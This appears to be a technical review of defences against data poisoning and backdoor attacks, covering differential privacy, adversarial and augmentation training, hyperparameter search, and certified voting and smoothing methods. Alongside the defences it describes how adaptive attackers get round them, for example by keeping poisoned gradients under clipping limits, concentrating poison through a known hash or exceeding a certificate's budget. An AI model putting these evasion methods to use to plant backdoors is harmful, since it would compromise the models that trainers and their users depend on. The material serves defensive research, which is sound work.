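*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. A third of the defences act during training. More than 73% of the papers test on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any model classifies well. Only about 20% use ImageNet-1K. Most test against attacks with visible triggers and false labels, and few against clean-label attacks. About 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

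About 58% of the papers in the review consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although the review's introduction says that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers". The count does not measure how thoroughly the papers do this, and it would include HARVEY on the basis of its copied aeroplane.

Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences at their default settings in more than 3,000 experiments. Spectral signatures often preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor in place. With this defence, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks, was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95% at 20%. The clean accuracy of Anti-Backdoor Learning fell from 80% with no poison to 18% at a poisoning rate of 20%, and it collapsed on ImageNet-1K. Only one of the 15 defences, a method for selecting clean data before training,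 kept both high accuracy and a low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K.

The review acknowledges that default settings probably understate how well some of the methods work, but they are closer to what a trainer faces than settings chosen after seeing which attack was used. The experiments cover only images, whereas malware detectors work on program files, on which these filters have been tested separately.

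Results also differ between papers that appear to run the same test. Blend is an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Zhu and colleagues report that its success rate against decoupled training is 3.8%, while Zhao and Wressnegger report 99.9%. Both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The strength of the pattern or some other detail may explain the gap. Chance also affects results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable.

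## Training that limits what any one sample can change

A filter has to classify samples as poisoned or clean, and an attacker can design poison that it misclassifies. A trainer can avoid the need to classify samples by treating them all alike and limiting how much any small group of them can change the model. Differentially private training guarantees such a limit mathematically. Three other methods have only experimental support: training on poison that the trainer generates, mixing or cutting up the training images, and choosing settings under which backdoors are hard to learn.

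### Differentially private gradient descent

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. If no single record has much effect on the trained model, nobody can learn much about that record by studying the model. The same limit applies to poisoned samples, since they are also records in the dataset.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step goes as follows:

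1. Draw a batch by including each training sample with a small probability $\gamma$, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each sample separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shorten it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise and move the parameters.

Writing $b$ for the expected batch size and $\sigma$ for the noise level, the step is

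$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}\right), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \bar g_i + z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

A server in shared training can clip participants' whole updates in the same way.

In the earlier batch of 100, 99 samples had a gradient of 1 and the attacker's sample had a gradient of −199, which brought the average to −1. With $C = 1$, clipping turns −199 into −1, and the average becomes (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, so the parameter still goes down almost as far as it should. If $\sigma = 1$, the noise in this average has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is also the most that one clipped sample can contribute, so a single sample's effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

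Ten poisoned samples whose gradients point in the same direction contribute 0.1 together, or ten times the noise. An attacker who knows $C$ would therefore supply more samples and keep each gradient under the limit, where clipping has no effect. Clean samples do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so they only weakly counteract what the model learns about it, and the attacker does not need to outnumber them in a batch.

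### What the guarantee proves about poisoning

Let $T(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from dataset $D$, and let $S$ be any set of possible models, such as all those that pass a certain malicious program. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one sample,

$$\Pr[T(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[T(D) \in S] + \delta$$

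Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, no longer the poisoning rate. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. When $\delta = 0$, the privacy is called pure.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a limit on poisoning. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the trainer will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to $k$ samples. Such an attack amounts to $k$ changes of one sample each, and under pure privacy each change multiplies a probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. After $k$ changes,

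$$\Pr[T(D_k) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, \Pr[T(D) \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one poisoned sample can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and five can make it at most 148 times as likely. Suppose one in 1,000 training runs on clean data yields a model that passes the attacker's program. One poisoned sample can raise that probability from 0.1% to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 14.8%. With seven samples the factor is 1,097, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer gives any protection. With 300 samples the factor has 131 digits. Keeping it to 148 for 300 samples would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.017, and few neural networks would learn much with the noise that this adds.

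Ma and colleagues define the attacker's cost $J$ as how far the model is from what the attacker wants, averaged over the randomness of training. They show that if $J$ cannot be negative, then $J(D_k) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$. To divide $J$ by $\tau$, the attacker must therefore change at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln \tau$ samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving $J$ takes at least 7 samples and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47.

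DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which gives the weaker guarantee with $\delta$ above zero. Each changed sample then also adds $\delta$ to the bound on an outcome's probability, and each later change multiplies that addition by $e^\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, these additions alone exceed 1 at 13 changed samples, so the guarantee no longer rules out an outcome that was impossible on clean data becoming certain.

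### Tighter proofs from 2026

Multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ once per sample misses much of the protection that DP-SGD gives, because a poisoned sample affects only the steps whose batch it enters. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) accounts for this. If the attacker adds $r$ samples, a random number $j$ of them land in a given batch. These can shift the sum of gradients by at most $jC$, which the analysis compares with noise of size $\sigma C$. At a sampling probability of 0.00256, which the paper uses in an illustration, about 77% of batches would contain none of 100 poisoned samples. The analysis then combines the steps numerically and treats each mix of added and removed samples separately.

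The resulting certificate is the best possible for an analysis that treats the model as a black box. It corrects Liu and colleagues' (2023) earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which did not account for the larger shift that several poisoned samples can cause together. However, the new certificate covers the most common prediction over many training runs, so the trainer has to train many models to estimate that prediction. The certificate also weakens with every additional pass through the data. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only eight to ten passes, and compare DP-SGD with a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, which is another way to obtain a certificate.

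Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise to the training samples and labels instead of the gradients. Their proofs can use a limit on how far the attacker alters each sample, as well as on how many are altered. The limit on changes to each sample may hold for an attacker who slightly retouches photographs, but it does not hold for one who writes entire malicious files.

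### Measured protection and its cost

Ma and colleagues attacked two simple models, logistic and ridge regression, which they made private by adding noise to the training objective or to the finished parameters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing 10 of 317 training points achieved little. On a dataset of 1,598 red wines with $\varepsilon = 1$, changing 100 samples made clear progress towards the attacker's goal of a high rating for the worst wine.

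All the attacks did less damage than the bound permits. The bound depends only on the privacy property, not on how the particular model learns, so the real limit may be lower. The attacks may also have been too weak, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between the damage done and the bound narrowed as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

Neural networks show the same pattern. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested DP-SGD against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image. The attacker slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the researchers repeated the attack on 20 targets. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against ordinary training. DP-SGD with a noise level of 0.05 cut this to 1%, although a bound like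 the one above guarantees no protection against 500 altered samples. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%.

A little under half of this reduction depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. When the attacker accounted for the clipping and noise while optimising the poison, the success rate rose from 1% to 40%. A noise level of 0.01 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but this adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time at that level.

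DP-SGD was even less effective against a large backdoor attack. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) put a small patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. DP-SGD lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 50% when the patch was a noisy checkerboard, but raised it from 80% to 94% when the patch was a Firefox logo. Clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 69% in both cases. The attack success rate probably rose because 2,500 copies of one patch produce gradients that point the same way. Clipping and noise weaken these gradients less than the varied gradients of clean images, so DP-SGD can impair the real task more than the backdoor.

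### Training on generated poison

Adversarial training is the standard defence against inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a finished model. The trainer generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Geiping and colleagues adapted the idea to poisoning. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poison and stand-in targets. In the main experiments, each image has a 75% chance of going into the poison part.
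2. Choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison part.
3. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps, altering the poison part so that training on it would push the model towards the false label on the targets.
4. Train the model on both parts with their correct labels.

The third step usually runs gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew. This method alters the poison until its gradient points the same way as the gradient for misclassifying the target. The defender runs it on the actual model and needs only five steps, whereas a real attacker has to use a stand-in for the victim's model and takes 250.

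The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The first five attacks aim at a single image and the last plants a backdoor.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Ordinary training | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
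| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, already pretrained | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

A model trained against gradient matching also resisted attacks not used in its training, which matters because a trainer rarely knows which attack to expect. But each figure comes from 20 trials, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20.

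To adapt to the defence, the attacker trained a stand-in model with the same defence and settings, then optimised the poison against it. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence inside the attacker's optimisation, but this weakened the attack because the added randomness obscured the gradients the attacker needed. Such a failure is poor evidence of safety, since an attacker might average over the randomness or search without gradients.

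The defence lowers accuracy somewhat and makes training much slower. Against Bullseye Polytope, with only the last layer retrained, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6% and training took 40 minutes instead of 8. Weaker settings gave little protection; with a quarter of each batch as stand-in poison, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Adversarial training against ordinary altered inputs cut the success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy to 77.8%. Spectral signatures stopped the attack completely without lowering accuracy, though the researchers had given that filter the exact number of poisoned images.

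The trainer also has to choose in advance a limit on how much the attacker may alter each image. Geiping and colleagues point out that without one, the attacker could change the data arbitrarily. In these tests, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Program files have no obvious equivalent to this limit.

Training against patches optimised to be the worst possible poison worked badly for backdoors with a visible patch. It took six hours and left the attack's success rate at 63% with a checkerboard patch and 80% with a logo. Training with random noise patches reduced the rate to 30% for the checkerboard but only to 66% for the logo. Pasting pieces of other training images into the training data worked best, reducing both rates to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy and almost no extra time. The attacker did not redesign either patch to counter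 these defences.

### Mixing and cutting up images

Pasting pieces of one training image into another is an established technique called CutMix. It is a form of data augmentation, in which the trainer varies the training samples so that the model learns more general features. Borgnia and colleagues tested several forms as defences:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels, giving $\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$ and $\tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$. A four-way version blends four.
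- CutMix replaces a random rectangle of one image with the same area of another, and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.
- Cutout blanks out a rectangle.
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

A targeted attack has to make the model mislabel one image while still classifying similar images correctly. Augmentation makes such small exceptions harder to learn. Cutting a random rectangle out of an image can also damage a trigger directly by removing part of the patch.

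In the backdoor test, the attacker put a patch on every training image of one class. CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 36%, and mixup did not reduce it at all. Clean accuracy rose from 85% to 94% with CutMix. The attack had probably caused the low starting figure, although the paper presents the rise as a gain. If every image of a class carries the patch, the network can learn the patch instead of the class, and failing on one class in ten would explain a drop of that size. When the attacker patched only 10% of the class's images, clean accuracy was 94% without a defence and 95% with CutMix, which reduced the attack success rate from 57% to 23%.

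Against Witches' Brew, the researchers also built an adaptive attacker, who optimised the poison on a stand-in model trained with the same augmentation:

| Augmentation | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four-way | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
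| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off holds only for the weaker defences. Mixup, CutMix and cutout each lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the more effective of the two attacks still succeeded against them at least 72% of the time. MaxUp kept both attacks' success rates at or below 20% but lowered accuracy by six points. It still had higher accuracy and lower attack success than DP-SGD at the 0.05 noise level.

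Against CutMix, the adaptive attack unexpectedly did worse than the basic one. A real attacker would use the basic attack, so the relevant figure is 75%. The result also suggests that the adaptive attack could have been stronger. The attacker adapted the stand-in model, but Borgnia and colleagues do not describe optimising the poison through the augmentation, by randomly mixing or cutting it at every step and keeping the changes that still work.

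Augmentation also adds code to the training pipeline, often from outside packages. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows that an attacker can insert a backdoor through the augmentation function and recommends that trainers inspect any external augmentation code. Malicious package releases like those of 2026 could deliver such a function.

### Choosing settings that resist backdoors

Many companies already search automatically for good hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate and batch size. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) extends this search to look for settings that also make backdoors hard to learn. The method leaves the training code unchanged, so it suits engineers who cannot rebuild their pipeline around a research defence.

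The trainer does not know which backdoor to expect, so Mithridates measures resistance with an artificial one that is especially easy to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input and always comes with the same label. Realistic backdoors use smaller or more complicated triggers, so they should require more poisoned data. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the artificial backdoor reaches about half of its maximum success rate.

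The method has four stages. The trainer searches for accurate settings as usual, then measures their resistance point. Next the trainer poisons the data at twice that rate and searches again, this time rewarding clean accuracy and penalising success of the artificial backdoor:

$$\max_{\lambda} \; \alpha \cdot \text{clean accuracy}(\lambda) - (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{backdoor success}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the settings. A trainer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut backdoor success by 100 points sets $\alpha$ to 100/103, or about 0.97. Finally, the trainer measures the resistance point of the new settings. In the experiments, the first search trained 99 models and the second trained 360.

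| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Resistance point, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% |

The attacker therefore needed between 2.5 and 5.3 times as much poison. The gain is small in absolute terms, since on CIFAR-10 an increase from 0.006% to 0.032% is an increase from three images to sixteen. Realistic backdoors needed more poison to begin with, and the amount rose about threefold. A single-pixel trigger went from needing about 97 images to 294, and a strong clean-label attack from 9 to 33. In shared training on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 9% of participants to have poisoned data, up from 4%.

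Accuracy falls quickly as resistance increases. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points, to below 50%.

The search included simple forms of clipping and noise, but it clipped the gradient of the whole batch. This takes less computation than clipping each sample's gradient, as DP-SGD does, but it provides no guarantee. In the example with a gradient of −199, the batch average would still point the wrong way after clipping.

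An adaptive attacker could poison fewer samples by using a trigger that covers more than 5% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test such triggers because they consider poisoning pointless when a patch that large can already fool many unpoisoned models. This may be a fair reason to exclude these triggers from a study of backdoors, but it leaves the model's owner exposed to the patch.

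The attacker's simpler response is to poison more samples. Mithridates assumes that this takes more effort, as it does for someone who has to create accounts and get past moderators. Malware that can overwrite a data store can change 1% of the samples about as easily as 0.01%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks on the training infrastructure.

They also measured how resistance affects rare classes. They removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and searched for resistant settings again. The new settings lowered accuracy on cats. Earlier research had found that DP-SGD also harms underrepresented groups more than others. A malware detector would have the same difficulty with a new family of malware, because its maker may at first have only a handful of files from that family.

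## Training methods that come with a proof

DP-SGD limits each sample's influence by shrinking its gradient. A trainer can also train many small models, each on a separate part of the data, and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned sample then changes at most one vote, so the vote count shows how many poisoned samples it would take to change the result. This certificate also covers adaptive attackers.

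### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they believe is the first certificate of this kind against an attacker who may insert or delete any training samples. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, meaning a number that depends only on that sample. Its remainder after division by $k$ decides which of $k$ parts the sample goes into.
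2. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
3. Run all $k$ models on a new input and return the most common label. In a tie, return the class with the smaller index number.

The hash assigns each sample to a part independently of the other samples, so inserting or deleting one changes only one part. If the trainer instead assigned samples to parts in rotation, one extra sample at the front would move all the others and change every part. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model trained on an unchanged part comes out exactly the same. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sorted the samples within each part and fixed the random seed.

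To derive the certificate, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ the number for some other class $c'$. At worst, one inserted or deleted sample turns a vote for $c$ into a vote for $c'$, which closes the gap by two. After $r$ changes the gap is still at least $n_c - n_{c'} - 2r$. The prediction stands while this is zero or more, or while it is one or more if $c'$ would win a tie. The largest safe number of changes is therefore

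$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if $c'$ has the smaller index and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $k = 250$, and 160 models label a program malicious, 70 label it harmless and 20 choose a third class. The gap is 90, so if "malicious" wins ties, the prediction survives 45 changes, which at worst leave the count at 115 to 115. If "harmless" wins ties, the formula gives (160 − 71)/2 = 44.5, which rounds down to 44.

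Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may have a different hash and be assigned to another part. A certificate for 45 changes therefore covers 22 altered samples.

The trainer sees only the dataset that may contain poison, but the guarantee still applies because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in either direction. If models trained on the poisoned data vote 160 to 70 and the attacker made at most 44 changes, then the clean data is within 44 changes of what the trainer has, and models trained on the clean data would have voted for the same label.

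The certificate also applies to backdoors. The defender counts the votes on the input as it arrives, including any trigger, and the certificate proves that poisoning did not change that input's label. The label can still be wrong, because a trigger that makes models trained on clean data misclassify an input will also make the certified vote wrong.

### What more parts cost

A certificate cannot exceed $k/2$, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results with a small convolutional network. The median certificate is the number of changes at which the vote still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

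| Dataset | Parts ($k$) | Samples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
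| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that 20 examples per model are enough for a good vote. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but the median certificate falls from 9 to 5 because the vote is right on barely half of the images. An ordinary network classifies about 94% of them correctly.

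Nine changes in 50,000 samples is also very little poison. Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack from the previous section, altered 500 images, which count as 1,000 changes. Certifying against that many changes on CIFAR-10 would take at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each, even if every model voted the same way.

DPA loses more accuracy on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) ran it on ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Splitting the training data into three parts lowered this to 35.9%, with a certificate that covered at most one poisoned image. With 16 parts, accuracy was 18.3% and the certificate could not exceed eight images.

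Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of parts grew, and training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. However, classifying new images took about six to eight times as long as with the single model.

Attackers who can change labels but not samples are much easier to certify against. In a variant of DPA for this case, each model trains on all the images but sees only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median certificate was 392 changed labels. Malware that can write to a table of labels, but not to the sample files, would fit this case.

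### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned sample takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) relax this assumption in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into $kd$ parts instead of $k$ and train $kd$ models. Each part goes to $d$ models, and each model trains on $d$ parts, which is still $1/k$ of the data.

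One poisoned sample now reaches $d$ models, but those models rarely all vote for the winner. Poisoning a model that votes for the winner $c$ can shrink the gap by two votes, poisoning one that votes for a third class can shrink it by one, and poisoning one that already votes for the runner-up cannot shrink it. If $d = 4$ and the four models vote for the winner, the winner, the runner-up and a third class, poisoning them all can shrink the gap by at most 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, compared with 8 in the worst case. The trainer calculates this maximum reduction for every part. The prediction is safe against $r$ changes if the sum of the $r$ largest reductions does not exceed the gap, after applying the same tie rule.

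The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies, in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Models trained | Accuracy without poison | Certified at 10 changes | Certified at 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, $k = 50$ | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| DPA, $k = 250$ | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
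| Finite Aggregation, $k = 250$, $d = 16$ | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% |

The gain is at most four percentage points and requires 16 or 32 times as many models. Accuracy without poison hardly changes, so the only drawback is the extra computation.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different samples to change for each test image. A real attacker poisons the data once, and the best change for one image may have no effect on another. For a single change, Wang and colleagues calculated that DPA with 50 parts certifies 67.9% of images when each is considered separately, while its accuracy on the whole test set can't fall below 68.8%.

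### Bagging and smoothing

In bagging, the trainer draws many random samples of the training data, called bags, trains a model on each and takes the most common prediction. Jia, Cao and Gong derived a certificate for it. A simplified version shows the idea. If $m$ of $n$ training samples are poisoned, a bag of $b$ random draws contains at least one of them with probability

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^{b}$$

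A model trained on a bag with no poisoned samples makes the same prediction as it would without the attack, so poisoning can change the probability of any label by at most $p$, the probability that a bag contains a poisoned sample. Poisoning therefore can't change the final prediction if the most probable label leads every other label by more than $2p$. With 10 poisoned samples among 50,000 and bags of 500 samples, $p$ is 9.5%, so a lead of just over 19 percentage points is enough.

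Nobody can train a model on every possible bag, so the trainer estimates the probabilities from a limited number of bags and accepts a small chance that a certificate is wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, random selection of this kind certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 poisoned samples and less than 25% at 20, with an error rate of 0.1%. DPA certified about 46% and 34% with no such error, though under a somewhat narrower threat model. Wang and colleagues add that the chance of a wrong certificate builds up as a deployed model classifies more inputs.

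Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data and takes the most common result over many noisy copies. Researchers first used it against altered test inputs. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy poisoned data looks much like the noisy clean data, so the result can't differ much either.

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to training labels by flipping each one with a fixed probability. They used linear classifiers so that they could calculate the outcome exactly instead of training many copies. According to Levine and Feizi, their median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered 175 changed labels. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image and certifies against a limited total distortion of the training set. Levine and Feizi calculate that its largest reported certificate covers a distortion equivalent to two pixels in total across 13,007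 images of the digits 1 and 7.

### Certificates from f-divergences

RAB trains on every poisoned image, so it needs enough noise to mask all of them together. Bagging leaves most poisoned images out of each bag, but its certificate gives no guarantee for a model trained on a bag that contains even one slightly altered image. Rose and Oprea combine the two methods by drawing a bag and then adding noise to its contents. They give a general way to prove what such a combination guarantees, and recover earlier certificates for bagging as special cases.

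An f-divergence is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The proof bounds the divergence between noisy bags from the clean data and noisy bags from the poisoned data. Bags with the same number $s$ of poisoned samples can share one bound, which leaves a short sum instead of an astronomical number of cases. If the attacker may move each of $m$ samples by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for one common divergence, the total variation distance, the bound is

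$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{b} \Pr[s \text{ poisoned samples in the bag}] \cdot \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small optimisation problem then checks whether any shift within the bound could put the runner-up ahead of the winner.

Noise improves on plain bagging through the factor in brackets, because plain bagging counts every poisoned bag as 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a bag with one poisoned image counts as only 0.68. With $\varepsilon = 2$ it counts as 0.95, so the noise barely helps. In experiments on MNIST, the certificates were likewise much larger than those of bagging at $\varepsilon = 1$ and nearly the same at $\varepsilon = 2$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is one pixel changed from black to white.

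Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. In a backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. The combined method certified more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training set (about 260 images) was poisoned. RAB's certificates were trivial when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

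Adding noise to the labels as well helped only on tasks with two classes. On the two-digit task, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. Malware detection usually has two classes, but most of its attackers would exceed the small distance limit, as the previous section noted. The proof also covers only replaced samples, not inserted ones.

### Bounding the training run itself

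Voting and smoothing require the trainer to build hundreds or thousands of models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that leaves ordinary training unchanged and calculates which parameter values an attacker could have made it produce. The paper also presents the framework as a tool for privacy and for removing data from trained models. In its simplest form, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. At every training step, it calculates the range of gradients that the allowed poison could cause and widens the limits accordingly. If every model within the final limits gives an input the same label, no allowed attack can change that label.

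The limits are always valid, but they can be far too wide. Suppose the model is one number $\theta$, which starts at 0 and should approach the average of 100 data points. Ninety-eight of the points are 1, and the attacker can set the other two anywhere from −1 to 3, which puts the average anywhere from 0.96 to 1.04. Each training step moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way to that average.

After one step, $\theta$ lies between 0.096 and 0.104. The method then calculates the next gradient for this whole range and subtracts it from the whole range of $\theta$, as if the two could vary independently. It therefore allows $\theta$ to be at its upper limit in the subtraction and at its lower limit in the gradient. In reality, a higher $\theta$ has a higher gradient, and subtracting that gradient pulls $\theta$ back. After 50 steps, the attacker can vary $\theta$ by about 0.08, but the calculated range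 is more than 9 wide, over twice the range of the data. The framework includes tighter ways to calculate the limits, which take more computation.

Exact certification removes this slack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test in one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training sample records whether the attacker changed it, and a constraint limits how many samples can be changed. The solution is the most damaging attack possible within that limit, so the guarantee is as strong as it can be without being false. This is the attacker's optimisation from the two-level problem in the first section, solved without approximation.

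Such problems quickly become hard to solve. A network with ReLU units, the common kind that output zero for negative inputs, needs an additional yes-or-no variable for every combination of unit, sample in the batch and training step. A network of 100 units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need 10 million of these variables. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues certify small, linear models exactly. They present the work as a proof of concept that can show what the best attacks look like and where the guarantees from looser methods weaken.

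Both methods certify a single training run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of samples, which the attacker may know. Retraining with a new seed requires a new certificate.

### How a certificate fails

The most obvious way to defeat a certificate is to use more poison than it allows. The trainer has to estimate how many samples an attacker could control, because these methods don't measure it. For submitted files, the trainer may have some basis for an estimate, such as the number of files from unknown sources. Malware that can overwrite a data store can exceed any of the budgets above.

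A certificate does not cover attacks that exceed its budget, though the defence may still help against them. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on the shrunken ImageNet with a backdoor triggered by a 16-by-16-pixel black square. The certificate for 16 parts covers at most eight changes.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, DPA with 16 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
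| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

An attack that used one black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67.4% of the time against a single model and 1.9% of the time against DPA with seven parts. Wang and Feizi's explanation is that a model needs a certain absolute number of examples to learn a backdoor. Splitting the data keeps the share of poison in each part about the same but leaves each model with fewer examples of the trigger.

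They poisoned images at random, so the poison spread evenly over the parts. An attacker who knows the hash could try to concentrate it in just over half of them. The certificate would still hold, because it already allows the attacker to choose the parts, but some of the protection beyond the certificate could be lost. DPA originally used the sum of the pixel values as its hash. Wang and Feizi replaced this with a sum that gives each pixel a random weight, which is harder to manipulate as long as the attacker does not learn the weights.

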